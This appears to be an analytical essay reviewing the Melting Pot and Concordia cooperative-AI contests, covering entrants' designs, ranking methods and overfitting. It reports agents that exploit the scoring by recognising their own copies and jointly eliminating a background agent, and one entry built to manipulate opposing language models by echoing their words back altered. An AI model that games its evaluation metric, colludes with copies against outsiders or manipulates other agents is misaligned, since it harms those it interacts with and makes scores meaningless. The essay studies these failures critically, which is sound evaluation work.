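| Team | Method | Prisoner's Dilemma | Territory: Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlshmallows | Hand-written rules | Collect red if any is in sight, then interact with the nearest player | Identify the background agents, attack them when reachable and take their walls |
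| monkey_king | Hand-written rules | Cooperate, but switch to red after repeated defections | Paint the home room and guard it, then become gradually more aggressive |
| Tess-v1 | Reward shaping | Large reward for interacting as a cooperator | Reward for painting a wall, and a larger one for removing a player |
| rookie | Value decomposition plus preset strategies | Each agent starts as a pure cooperator or a pure defector | Identify the focal agents, then expand into other players' rooms |
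| MeltingTeam | Actor-critic learning | Reward for mutual cooperation only | Train one agent alone, then add others in stages |

AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* let contestants design agents however they liked, including writing them by hand, as long as the agents didn't connect to outside resources during the test. This follows the philosophy of Agapiou and colleagues, who write that "anything goes" in training because all agents ultimately face a rigorous evaluation.

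Marlshmallows wrote a separate set of rules for each game. In Territory: Rooms, its agents use a standard search method to find the shortest path to a goal, treating any square that a background agent could zap as an obstacle. They track when an opponent last fired so they can approach while its beam recharges. An injured agent retreats to the reachable point farthest from the enemy.

Trivedi and colleagues attribute the success of this approach to how easily the team could improve it. The developers watched the agents play, and when they found a mistake, they changed the rule that caused it. The games are simple enough for a person to understand, and Trivedi and colleagues suspect that trained agents would do relatively better in games with less obvious rules.

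The Prisoner's Dilemma rules also explain why Marlshmallows did badly there. Its agents collected red no matter whom they were about to meet, so they defected against one another as well. When two agents meet, they earn about 1.7 each if both have added two red resources to their starting pair, and about 2.7 each if both have added two green.

The other hand-written entry, monkey_king, was more restrained, so hand-coding doesn't by itself lead to attacking strangers at the first opportunity. Its agents use the colours of particular pixels to identify what is on each tile, then apply rules. In Territory: Rooms they spend the first 35 steps painting their own room and then stand guard in the middle of it. If a neighbour paints over their wall, they repaint it and the neighbour's side too. If someone breaks through a wall, they wait at the gap and shoot. From step 100 they take unoccupied walls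 next door. They don't invade the room above until step 200, and then only if most of it looks unclaimed.

Tess-v1 trained its agents with its own rewards in place of the games' rewards, a technique called reward shaping. In Clean Up, the game rewards agents only for eating apples, so they have difficulty learning that cleaning is useful. Tess-v1 recorded which agents had cleaned in the last ten steps and rewarded them whenever anyone ate an apple, which taught them where to clean as well as how.

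The same technique could also teach aggression. In Allelopathic Harvest, Tess-v1 rewarded its agents for planting red and for eliminating, or "zapping", players who planted anything else. The agents zapped so often that the team halved the reward for it. But when the agents trained mostly with one another, everyone soon planted red and the agents unlearned the value of zapping. To give them targets, the team filled twelve of the sixteen places with agents that acted at random.

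The rookie agents used value decomposition. Each agent has a network that estimates the value Qᵢ of its possible actions from what it has seen. During training, the algorithm adds the estimates together,

Q_total = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ,

and adjusts all the networks so that the sum predicts the reward of the whole team. In the test each agent simply picks the action with its own highest value. This makes it easier for agents to learn behaviour that pays off through a teammate, such as cleaning the river. It also builds in the idea that the focal agents are a team with a common reward, which wasn't true of the games but was a good description of how the contest scored them. The team added a few simple computer-controlled players in training so that its agents would meet some selfish ones.

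MeltingTeam's approach came closest to the multi-agent reinforcement learning the organisers had called for. The team used actor-critic learning, in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. The actor learns from whether an action turned out better or worse than that estimate. The team gave some agents social "personas" that made them gain or lose from the group's average reward, and had agents share network weights so that each learned from the others' experience.

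Several of the team's ideas for handling unfamiliar agents failed. Training with the organisers' public bots slowed everything down and didn't help much, and switching between scenarios made training unstable. In an early version for Territory: Rooms, the agents never left their own rooms. The team then taught a single agent to explore while the other eight did nothing, and added active players afterwards.

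Most of these teams handled Allelopathic Harvest by settling on red in advance, so their focal agents didn't have to agree on a colour during play. Marlshmallows (which also submitted a green version), monkey_king, Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam all did this. But one of the public scenarios places four focal players who prefer red among twelve bots that plant green. According to their notes, the designers expect the four to go along with green, which an agent committed to red can't do. MeltingTeam had wanted its agents to adapt to whichever colour was ahead, but ran out of time.

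### How agents recognised their own side

A contestant could submit a single agent, and the server would put copies of it in all the focal seats. The copies could therefore be programmed to recognise each other by their opening moves. Several teams did this, with agents that performed a fixed series of moves and treated any player who didn't perform them as an outsider. The rules allowed it because the organisers' ban on communication between agents exempted visible actions.

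Marlshmallows had the most elaborate system. At the start of Territory: Rooms, every focal agent turns and fires its claiming beam, which is used for painting, in a set pattern. Any neighbour that does something else must be a background agent. A focal agent can typically see only four of the other eight players at that point, so the team added a greeting for later meetings, in which two players each fire the claiming beam when they first come into view of each other. A background agent might do this by accident, but a focal agent has only eight other players to greet and uses the beam for nothing else, so any player that fires it more than eight times must be a background agent.

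Qin and colleagues had their agents first paint only the middle of the walls in each of the four directions, a pattern the bots were unlikely to produce. In Allelopathic Harvest, where a player takes on the colour it last planted, their agents were supposed to identify themselves by turning blue, an unpopular colour, but this failed because the colour codes were swapped.

In Clean Up, agents used recognition mainly to divide the work. Marlshmallows' agents walk to the west wall and line up. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the rest go to harvest apples. A cleaner switches to harvesting after seeing no dirt for 20 steps, or after seeing enough other players in the water (two for one cleaner, three for the other). The monkey_king agents form a similar line by step 30 and divide the roles according to how many of them there are.

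That isn't antisocial. People also divide up work more easily when they know who belongs to their group, and without some such convention all the agents might go to the river at once, or none of them. But the line-up gives the focal agents an advantage that has little to do with cooperating with strangers, because the players they coordinate with are copies of themselves.

Recognizing other agents becomes a problem when agents use it to decide whom to harm. Trivedi and colleagues describe a case from Territory: Rooms in which two focal agents cooperated well with each other at the expense of the third player, the only background agent. They coordinated to eliminate it and then shared the territory.

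The organisers' Clean Up case is more ambiguous. The background agents would clean the river if they saw a focal agent cleaning it. The focal agents lined up to identify one another, got the background agents to start cleaning, and then switched permanently to eating apples. The organisers say in the appendix that this needn't lead to an antisocial outcome. If nobody had started cleaning, the river would have stayed dirty and everyone might have gone hungry, so the background agents may well have been better off than with passive focal agents, though probably worse off than with focal agents that took turns cleaning.

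### Why a less cooperative policy could win

An invented example shows how the ranking treated such behaviour. Suppose two focal agents and one outsider share a piece of land peacefully and earn 10 points each. Social welfare is 30 and focal return is 10. If the focal agents instead push the outsider aside, they earn 14 each and the outsider earns 1. Social welfare falls to 29, but focal return rises to 14, so the less cooperative policy wins.

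If the worst baseline in this scenario earned 4 and the best earned 12, the peaceful policy would score (10 − 4) ÷ 8 = 0.75 and the aggressive one (14 − 4) ÷ 8 = 1.25. The best baseline would score 1 on the organisers' scale, so only the aggressive policy would beat it.

More generally, a change in behaviour that gains each of m focal agents g points and reduces the outsiders' total by L points lowers social welfare when L is greater than m × g. In the example, L is 9 and m × g is 8. L did not affect the ranking, so a policy that gained one point for its own side by making outsiders lose a hundred would still have moved up.

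Trivedi and colleagues compared the returns of focal and background agents for the top twelve teams, and found that teams with a high focal return often left the background agents with little. The pattern was especially strong for hand-written entries. Low background returns don't prove bad behaviour by themselves, because an agent that punishes a free rider or refuses to be exploited by a defector also lowers the other side's earnings, and the organisers wanted agents to do these things. But together with the recordings of agents killing a bot and dividing its land, the low returns make it hard to argue that the ranking measured cooperation reliably.

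Before the contest, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page described the scenarios as requiring agents to cooperate to earn a high return, for example by punishing defectors. The Territory: Rooms case is a counterexample. The organisers had reason to expect such problems. A year earlier, Agapiou and colleagues had suggested that researchers also measure the background agents' return, to detect harm to outsiders. They did not use total reward as the main measure because it is always zero in the full suite's zero-sum games, but none of the four contest games is zero-sum.

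Social welfare would also have been an imperfect safeguard. When a player in Territory: Rooms disappears, its walls become free for others to claim. If the remaining players take them all quickly, the total reward may hardly change, even though one player now gets nothing.

### The organisers' lessons, and their case for success

Trivedi and colleagues draw three lessons, the first of which is that hand-written policies overfitted to the focal score more than learned ones did. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and hadn't accounted for people who would hand-code policies to exploit it.

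This description is fair but puts too much weight on the method. The trained entry from rookie also relied on telling its own side from the bots, using strategies the team had built in. MeltingTeam wrote that the ideal approach to the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with focal agents and defect against the background, but it trained pure cooperators because it found the two groups too hard to tell apart from images. So at least two of the teams that used learning saw the same opportunity as Marlshmallows but found it harder to exploit. Better learning methods would probably have made the problem worse, and banning hand-written agents would only have hidden it for a while.

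The second lesson is about averaging scores over games. The organisers write that ranking teams on each game separately would have kept a team from winning by doing well on only a few. They add that the final, held-out scenarios may have resembled the public ones more than they had expected, and that more varied scenarios would help. Some of this resemblance was deliberate, because they had built the two sets to be similar. Adding variety involves a trade-off, because contestants can't prepare sensibly for a test that has nothing in common with the public scenarios.

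Third, the organisers think that scoring entries on several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. This proposal comes closest to addressing the cause, since contestants had optimised the score that decided the prizes. It doesn't settle which measures to use or how to combine them into a ranking.

The organisers nevertheless consider the contest a success, partly because it attracted many people from varied backgrounds. They also argue that it advanced multi-agent reinforcement learning, since several entries beat the published baselines. That argument is weakened by the fact that a hand-written entry won. But some of the eight teams that beat the baseline did use reinforcement learning, and their results show limited progress, though some of it came from rewards and opening moves that the teams had designed for these particular games.

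Their remaining argument, that studying the entries showed how to improve the evaluation of cooperative intelligence, is the most convincing. In the abstract for the NeurIPS session, Trivedi and colleagues said an overarching goal was to find out what current definitions of cooperative intelligence lead contestants to build. They got a clear answer, and probably a cheap one, for $10,000 in prizes plus computing costs. The 23 teams were competing for money and a publication, so they had good reason to look for loopholes in the measure, which a research group testing only its own agents has little reason to do. Trivedi and colleagues planned to apply what they had learned to the Concordia contest.

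## How the Concordia contest tested language-model agents

For the second contest, the organisers replaced Melting Pot's maps and beams with conversation. Each agent played a person, such as a fruit merchant or a worker facing a wage cut, who could bargain, make promises and try to persuade others. This is closer to how people cooperate, but it meant that a language model ran the simulated world and helped with the scoring.

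### One turn at a fruit market

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presented Concordia, a software library for simulating social situations. Concordia works like tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where players say what their characters attempt and a "game master" tells them what happens. In Concordia the game master is a program built around a language model, and it exchanges messages with the agents in plain English.

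One of the contest logs that Smith and colleagues published shows an agent playing Maeve Parsnipvale, who is selling bruised apples to another merchant, Linnea. A turn in such a negotiation works like this:

1. The game master sends Maeve's agent an observation, for instance that Linnea has offered one coin per apple.
2. The agent's scaffold adds the observation to a long-term memory and looks up earlier events that bear on it. Maeve's whole history would be too long for the model to process every turn, so the scaffold's components each produce a short passage on one subject, such as her character, her plans or her money.
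3. The scaffold combines these passages into a prompt and calls the contest's language model, Gemma 2 9B, to ask what Maeve does next.
4. Gemma answers in a sentence or two. Here Maeve says that one coin is a bit low and suggests one and a quarter.
5. The game master works out the result and writes it down as an event. It also updates the quantities it tracks, such as each character's money, and sends out new observations.

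Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as LLM(f(o)), where o is the observation, f is the contestant's scaffold and LLM is the language model. Beginners started with a scaffold that has the model answer what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the character is, and what such a person does in such a situation. Vezhnevets and colleagues took these questions from March and Olsen's work on how people choose their actions. An agent built this way looks for appropriate behaviour and doesn't calculate which action would earn the highest reward, so contestants who wanted that calculation had to add it.

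Small models can be bad at that. Earlier in the same log, Maeve says she paid two coins for each apple, then offers to sell them for one and a half. If she was telling the truth, her later price of one and a quarter would lose her three-quarters of a coin per apple. She may have been bluffing, or Gemma may have lost track of the sums, but the transcript doesn't show which.

Mistakes could also come from the organisers' side. The game master had to interpret free text correctly, and each environment used a scorer based on a language model to turn the outcome into a number. A mistake at either step would change an agent's score for reasons unrelated to how well it cooperated.

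### Five situations and 14 held-out scenarios

The organisers built five substrates and, before the contest began, tagged each one with the abilities they expected it to require.

| Substrate | Situation | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then commit to a move in a series of small games: Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, convention following |
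| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourite pubs want to end up in the same one, and a pub may unexpectedly be closed | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
| Haggling | Two to four merchants in Fruitville bargain over prices for several rounds | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers decide each day whether to strike against a boss who has cut wages | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
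| State Formation | The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to bring their own villagers along | Negotiation, persuasion |

In Chicken, each player wants the other to back down, but both do badly if neither does. In Stag Hunt, hunting together gives the best outcome, but anyone who turns up alone gets nothing. The five substrates therefore cover different obstacles to cooperation. Striking workers have to resist free riding, while friends choosing a pub mostly want the same thing but can still end up at different pubs.

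For the final evaluation, the organisers made 14 held-out scenarios by changing the time and place of these stories, the number of players and the background characters. Most background characters were open to cooperation, but some weren't, to also test whether an agent would notice that it had nothing to gain by cooperating with them.

Each contestant had to submit one agent for all of this. It had to play whichever characters the organisers assigned, with memories, personalities and social positions its designer had never seen, among partners whose habits were also unknown. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", borrowing the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's own place in it.

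The held-out round tested whether an agent could handle new people and settings within a familiar kind of problem. CBMM had announced a test on "new social situations", but the contestants knew all five basic dilemmas and could prepare for them. The team behind super_agent, one of the finalists, adapted its strategy to each type of scenario. The round therefore didn't test whether an agent could apply what it had learned from haggling over apples, for example, to sharing a fishing ground.

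### The protocol counts cooperators, but the ranking used returns

Smith and colleagues divide the possible strategies in each scenario into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, in the manner of the economist Thomas Schelling, who reduced many social problems to a choice between two options. Their protocol then scores a focal agent by what happens in the whole group:

protocol score = players acting cooperatively ÷ all players.

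This is more practical than adding up rewards because nobody has to decide whether a coin for Maeve is worth as much as a coin for Linnea or an evening in the right pub.

The contest ranking instead used the agents' own average returns, as the Cooperative AI Foundation had announced. An agent can raise one measure while lowering the other. Suppose there are five workers, and a strike succeeds if at least four of them walk out. Success gives every worker 10 points, and each striker loses 3 points in wages. If four strike and the fifth keeps working, the fifth earns 10 and the protocol score is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Joining the strike would raise the protocol score to 1 but cut the fifth worker's return to 7.

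The organisers relied on their choice of scenarios to ensure that agents with higher returns were also better at getting others to cooperate. But Smith and colleagues say only that defection typically reduced the defector's own return, so the ranking measures cooperation only in the cases where it did. They give no figures for how often the agent with the best return also got the most people to cooperate.

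### From scores to Elo ratings

Settings within each substrate varied at random, which made raw scores hard to compare. A merchant who starts with good apples and a generous customer will do better than one with neither. Smith and colleagues therefore ranked the entries mainly by Elo, a rating system from chess that uses only wins and losses. In the first round, the entries generally didn't play each other, so a win presumably meant getting a better result than another entry in the same scenario.

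Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give the formula for the probability that A beats B:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400)).

MegaMind led after the evaluation round with a rating of 1588. The baseline, the organisers' ready-made rational_agent, had 1477, which gives MegaMind an expected win rate of about 65% against it. Against the fifth-placed hgyun_loss_aversion_agent, rated 1562, MegaMind's expected win rate is only about 54%, and even against the last-placed entry, rated 1412, it is about 73%.

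Only five entries went through to the final, so small differences in rating mattered. The sixth-placed agent, larg_best_option_agent, had an Elo rating of 1558, four points below the fifth. The fifth-placed agent would beat it 51% of the time by the Elo formula. Noise can easily change the order of agents this close together, and Smith and colleagues published the ratings without margins of error.

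Elo also has problems that more data wouldn't solve. It gives each agent a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In rock-paper-scissors, all three options get the same rating. Near-copies of an agent also distort the ratings. Lanctot and colleagues describe a case where A beats C 90% of the time, but Elo predicts only about 63% once ten copies of a middling agent B are added to the pool. Every Concordia entry ran on the same model and several shared a central idea, so similar agents were a realistic concern.

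### How the ranks moved under other rules

Smith and colleagues recalculated the ranking with methods from voting theory, as Lanctot and colleagues had proposed. Each scenario becomes a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and a voting rule combines the ballots. They used three rules:

- **Copeland's method** compares every pair of agents. The one that more voters prefer gets a point, and a tie gives each half a point.
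- **Ranked pairs** starts with the most lopsided of these pairwise victories and works down, leaving out any result that would contradict the ones already accepted.
- **Iterative maximal lotteries** looks for a mixture of agents that no other mixture beats on average. The agents in it take the top places, and the procedure starts again with the rest.

They also tried an experimental version that counts each run as a vote, without first combining the runs of a scenario. The table shows the leading agents' ranks in the evaluation round, with ties marked "=".

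| Agent | Elo | Maximal lotteries | Copeland | Labelled "ranked pairs" | Single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4= |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4= |
| larg_best_option_agent | 6 | 7 | 7= | 4 | 6 |
| xaurish_v2v_agent | 7 | 3 | 2= | 6= | 9 |

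MegaMind did well under every rule. Its Copeland score was 25 out of a possible 25, which means it beat every other agent in pairwise comparisons. Voting theorists call such a candidate a Condorcet winner. According to *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024), Elo doesn't always rank a Condorcet winner first, though it did here.

Below MegaMind the order depended heavily on the rule. Smith and colleagues write that the top three were consistently the strongest whatever the method, but super_agent was third by Elo and sixth by Copeland, and fluffyagent fell from second to fifth under maximal lotteries. The eventual winner, taehun_cgcal, moved most of all, from a share of second place to thirteenth. (The appendix also claims that it was never among the top five in this round, which three of these columns contradict.)

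The lottery scores explain part of the instability. The agents super_agent, xaurish_v2v_agent and taehun_cgcal have 17.43, 17.31 and 17.25 points. The decimals add up to about 1, so they look like the agents' shares of a single mixture. If so, the three either beat one another in a circle or tied, and no ranking among them is really right. When each run counts as a vote, the top five agents form such a group.

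The column labelled "ranked pairs" may show Copeland scores for a different set of votes. Its scores add up to 325, the number of possible pairs among 26 agents, and Copeland's method always produces that total. A Condorcet winner would also have come first alone under ranked pairs if the votes were the same. The column still shows that the ranks change with the counting method, but it may not show how ranked pairs would rank the agents.

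So many results were close that a team's exact place among the first seven is weak evidence of how good its agent was. The choice of finalists was also somewhat arbitrary, since Copeland's rule would have put xaurish_v2v_agent in the final instead of super_agent.

### The cross-play final

In the final, the five best agents by Elo played with one another and with the rational_agent baseline. The Melting Pot contest had no such round. The Concordia final matters as a test of cooperation with strangers because each finalist met agents that other people had built to do well, whereas the organisers' background characters have habits that their designers chose.

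Elo ratings in the two rounds aren't directly comparable, since each set averages 1500 and the finalists were a stronger group. An agent's distance from the baseline, which took part in both rounds, is a better measure.

| Agent | Elo points above baseline, evaluation | Elo points above baseline, final | Place in final by Elo | Place in final by voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 87 | 102 | 1 | 1 |
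| fluffyagent_v16 | 100 | 79 | 2 | 2 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 85 | 74 | 3 | 3 |
| super_agent | 89 | 17 | 4 | 5 |
| MegaMind | 111 | −26 | 6 | 4 |

Every method ranks the same three agents first, second and third, and they won the prizes in that order. Three of the five finalists kept most of their advantage over the baseline. MegaMind lost all of its advantage and had the lowest Elo rating, 1433, below the baseline's 1459.

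The voting rules nevertheless put MegaMind fourth, ahead of super_agent and the baseline. Both rankings can be right if MegaMind narrowly beat the two weakest agents and lost heavily to the three strongest. Copeland's method would then credit it with two full victories and ignore the size of its defeats. Elo reflects how often an agent wins overall, so the frequent losses would lower MegaMind's rating. It would be unfair to call MegaMind the worst finalist from Elo alone, but no method ranks it near the top.

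MegaMind's design may explain this result. The agent contained several "expert" personalities and chose the one that seemed best for countering its current opponents. Perhaps this worked well against the organisers' characters, who follow fairly definite patterns, but less well against agents that were also adapting. Chance could also explain the result, because without margins of error nobody can tell how much the ratings would change if the organisers repeated the final.

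### What the agents found hard

Smith and colleagues also rescaled the raw scores so that 0 is the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 is the highest. The average was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005, so repeating the same test would give nearly the same average, though a different set of scenarios might not.

The room for improvement left by an average of 0.426 depends on what the maximum score requires in each scenario, so the average does not mean that agents were 43% cooperative. Suppose a seller would accept any price above 1 coin and a buyer would pay up to 5. The seller could gain at most 4 coins, and an even split at a price of 3 gives each side 2. If the top of the scale is the best result for one player, this fair deal scores 0.5. The averages for individual scenarios varied widely, with several above 0.5 and one close to 0.9.

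To find out what made scenarios difficult, Smith and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates how much each tag raises or lowers the score, while allowing agents to differ in how strongly they respond to it. Five tags went with lower scores, by between 10 and 20 percentage points each:

- **Persuasion:** convincing others by argument
- **Convention following:** picking up shared norms and keeping to them
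- **Negotiation:** getting a good result by talking with others
- **Discouraging antisocial behaviour:** recognising uncooperative acts and sanctioning them appropriately
- **Coordination:** aligning one's choices with other people's

Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the test works, since agents struggled where it required cooperation. They had also fixed the tags before seeing any entries, so they couldn't have chosen labels to fit the results. But there were few scenarios, and the tags overlap with the substrates. In the published list, only Reality Show has the convention tag, and every substrate except Haggling has the persuasion tag. If the individual scenarios simply inherited these labels, the effect of persuasion can't be separated from other differences between Haggling and the rest of the substrates. Agents might do worse outside Haggling because persuading people is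 hard, or because those stories are longer and have more characters, or because their theoretical maximum is harder to reach.

A related analysis used a method called Measurement Layouts to estimate the abilities of individual agents. The method treats each scenario as a set of demands and infers how much of each ability an agent has from its scores. Persuasion was the main ability that separated the best agents from the rational_agent baseline. The lowest-scoring agents stood out for being bad at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

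This lead is plausible because persuasion should help an agent in a contest where most actions are things people say. However, it has the same weakness as the tag analysis, and it covers only agents whose scores the method could predict reasonably well. The method predicted scores about as well as ordinary linear regression and worse than XGBoost, a standard machine-learning technique. For some agents, every model did worse than guessing the agent's average score. "Persuasion" is probably best understood here as a name for doing well in a certain group of scenarios. Confirming that the best agents are better at persuading people would require a direct test, such as giving different agents the same reluctant listener and counting how often the listener changes their mind.

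### Fifteen agents above the baseline, or five?

In its results post, the Cooperative AI Foundation reported that 15 of the 25 submissions did better than its highest baseline. Smith and colleagues found only five, but they were counting submissions that were significantly better than rational_agent, so both figures appear to be correct.

Fifteen agents ranked above the baseline, rational_agent, by Elo score, some of them only narrowly. Just_In_Time, in fifteenth place, had 1480 points to the baseline's 1477, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.4% against it. The agents in twelfth to fourteenth place led the baseline by 20 to 25 points, for expected win rates of about 53% to 54%. Under the alternative voting rules, between 13 and 15 agents finished above the baseline.

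The figure of five comes from a regression that compares each agent's scores with the baseline's. The regression includes a separate term for every scenario, so differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison, and it gives a 95% range of plausible values for each agent's advantage. Smith and colleagues count an agent as significantly better only if that whole range lies above zero. If all 25 agents were really only as good as the baseline, fewer than one would pass by luck on average. Five is well above that, so some entries were real improvements.

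The evidence doesn't show whether the other ten or so agents were slightly better than the baseline or about the same. Fifteen agents ranked above the baseline, but five is a closer estimate of how many teams found a better way to build a cooperative agent. Beating the baseline was also a modest achievement, because rational_agent was a preset that came with the contest, not the product of two months' work.

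### What the entries tried to do

The contestants described what they intended their agents to do, but the agents didn't always do it. Smith and colleagues had a language model read each team's code and judge whether the agent's recorded behaviour followed the strategy in the code. Agents often departed from their strategy by getting distracted from their task, making selfish choices their designers hadn't planned, or losing sight of their goal. An agent's final rank is therefore limited evidence about the idea behind it, because the agent may have failed when Gemma couldn't carry out a good strategy.

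Taehun Cha described the core of his winning agent, taehun_cgcal, as inferring the common ground between the other agents "while not forgetting personal expected profit". *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, an announcement by his research group, names the same two considerations. In a price negotiation, the common ground would be the range of prices that leave both sides better off than no deal. An agent that looks for this range first is less likely to lose a deal by holding out for the best price, and considering its own profit keeps it from conceding everything. This approach would also help with capable partners who are looking for a deal, which fits the agent's success in cross-play. But nobody seems to have tested the agent without the common-ground step, so this explanation of why it won is still a guess.

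Hyeonggeun Yun's hgyun_loss_aversion_agent, which took third prize, used an idea from behavioural economics called loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The agent gave every possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss. Other leading entries were also cautious; super_agent followed a fixed risk-averse strategy, and larg_best_option_agent chose whatever reduced risk while still serving its goals. But a different entry with "loss aversion" in its name finished one Elo point below the baseline, so either the idea needs careful implementation or something else made Yun's agent good.

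Many teams tried to model the other characters' minds. The runner-up, fluffyagent_v16, first worked out a structured picture of the world and the people in it, then reasoned about it using a prompt that cast the model as a "trusted advisor" versed in game theory. BIGAINLCo_synthetic_tom, in tenth place by Elo, inferred other characters' goals and beliefs and tried to deduce the payoffs. The eighth-placed agent, scott_code_agent, used Python code to calculate the value of each action and the language model to make judgements about agreements and relationships. That division seems sensible with a model that is poor at arithmetic.

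Warmer designs didn't do noticeably better. J7_se7en, which asked the model layers of questions about emotions, social standing and group dynamics, came last. FairAltruisticV2 also finished below the baseline. These results are weak evidence that fairness doesn't help, because a long chain of questions gives a small model many chances to go wrong, and an agent's name is a poor guide to its behaviour.

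Two entries tried to recognize copies of themselves, much as the winner of the 2023 contest had. Sherlock tried to identify other Sherlock agents, which its designers called potential "colluders", and changed its strategy depending on whether any were present. Secret_AIgent tried to detect clones so that identical agents could cooperate. Its team also used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find helpful personality traits. Both entries finished below the baseline, with ratings of 1441 and 1460. Recognition is probably harder in conversation than on a map, because all the Concordia entries used the same language model and a copy might not sound very different from another agent.

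The most openly hostile design was peace_agent. Its team said it repeated what opponents had said they would do, selectively and with changes, to exploit the way language models pick up patterns from the text they read. An opponent that had announced a hard bargain might read a softened version of its own words and continue from there. The published rankings contain no agent under that name, so it isn't clear whether this worked. The team described the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment", which was true of the prizes, since one team could move up only if another moved down, but not of the scenarios.

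Smith and colleagues also had a language model rate the agents from 1 to 5 on ten traits, including fairness, empathy, aggressiveness and consistency. Agents with better ratings tended to earn higher returns, which the researchers offer as evidence that cooperative behaviour often succeeded. This evidence is weakened because the model read transcripts that recorded how the negotiations went, and it may have rated agents more favourably when they did well. The summary of Maeve's negotiation, for example, praises her adaptability and cooperative intent but does not address whether she sold her apples at a loss.

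### The limits of these results

Several contestants reported that their agents scored much higher in the development round than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues think the agents may have overfitted to particular scenarios, in which case the low scores don't show the limit of what language models could do. Alternatively, the held-out scenarios may have been harder, as one would expect where the organisers had added uncooperative characters. Running the baseline in both rounds would help to distinguish these explanations.

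They also point out that Gemma sometimes produced nothing relevant to the task, which makes cooperation difficult to study. The scores do not distinguish an agent that fails to strike because Gemma's output was irrelevant from one that chose to free-ride. The 14 scenarios cover a small part of the situations in which agents might need to cooperate, and they use only text, without gestures, images or tone of voice.

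In the checklist accompanying the paper, Smith and colleagues go further and refer to "the inability for us to gain meaningful insights about cooperation in the contest agents". This may just be careless wording, because the paper does draw conclusions about cooperation, but it is a good reason not to rely on the more detailed ones. The results support the claims that a few entries beat a simple baseline and that taehun_cgcal did best among the finalists, but they are much less informative about which abilities cooperation requires.

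The results also come from a single model, Gemma 2 9B, which was released in 2024 and was small even for that year. The scores therefore don't show what the models of 2026 can do. A stronger model might follow the same scaffolds more faithfully or make many of them unnecessary. It might also be better at manipulating its partners. The organisers released the scenarios, the contestants' agents and the version of Concordia they had used, so other researchers can run the same agents with a different model and compare the results.

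## Contest scores as measures of cooperation

An agent can score well in a cooperation contest without being good at cooperating, for three reasons. Its designers may have fitted it to the public scenarios, so that it does badly on new ones. The held-out scenarios may be so similar to the public ones that a fitted agent does well on those too. Or the score may reward the wrong conduct, so an agent can succeed in completely new scenarios while treating its partners badly. All three allow benchmark engineering, but they need different fixes. Hiding the test scenarios better helps detect a fitted agent but does not correct a badly chosen score.

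### Agents that do worse on new scenarios

The best evidence of this is that several Concordia contestants told Smith and colleagues their scores dropped between development and the final evaluation. The drop could be due to overfitting, harder held-out scenarios, or at least two other causes.

One possible explanation is that the organisers changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. A team comparing a later score with a high one from before the change might see a drop even if its agent handled new scenarios well. The change wouldn't explain a gap between two scores that both came after it, but Smith and colleagues don't say which development scores the contestants had in mind.

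Luck also inflates a team's best score. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good versions of its agent, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the 20 scores will be about 0.09 too high on average. Concordia's leaderboard was volatile enough that several teams stopped trying for the highest single score and aimed for consistent scores instead.

Overfitting probably explains some of the drop, but how much is unknown. There is less evidence of overfitting in the Melting Pot contest, since as many teams beat the best baseline in the final as in development.

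### Held-out scenarios that are too familiar

Scores may drop only slightly between rounds because the new scenarios resemble the old ones, so a small drop isn't necessarily a good sign. Trivedi and colleagues suspected afterwards that the two sets of scenarios in the Melting Pot contest had been too similar.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this matters. Some of the public bots cooperate until other players have defected on them a fixed number of times, then defect for the rest of the game. Team rookie wrote that these bots encouraged it to defect. If a player meets only a bot that tolerates two defections, defecting every time earns 5 from each of the first two meetings and 1 from each later one, while cooperating every time earns 3 per meeting. Defecting is ahead by 11 to 9 after three meetings, the two are level at 12 after four, and cooperating is ahead only from the fifth meeting on.

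The best policy therefore depends on how tolerant the bots are and how often players meet, both of which contestants could estimate from the public scenarios. The same calculation works against a hidden bot that follows the same rule, even though the agent has never met it.

Concordia's held-out scenarios also reused familiar dilemmas, but the reported drop in scores suggests they were different enough to be difficult for the agents. If so, the agents generalized poorly, and the test was fairly good at detecting it.

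### Scores that reward the wrong conduct

The evidence that contest scores were imperfect measures of cooperation is strongest for the Melting Pot contest, where attacking outsiders could raise an agent's rank and averaging let teams make up for very bad results in some games. Both Melting Pot and Concordia ranked agents by their own returns, so the rankings don't show whether an agent's partners also gained. In the survey after the Concordia contest, some contestants complained that Elo ratings sometimes didn't match their intuitive idea of cooperation. They had a stake in the ranking, and although they may well have been right, their complaint doesn't establish that uncooperative agents won.

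### What research on leaderboards has found

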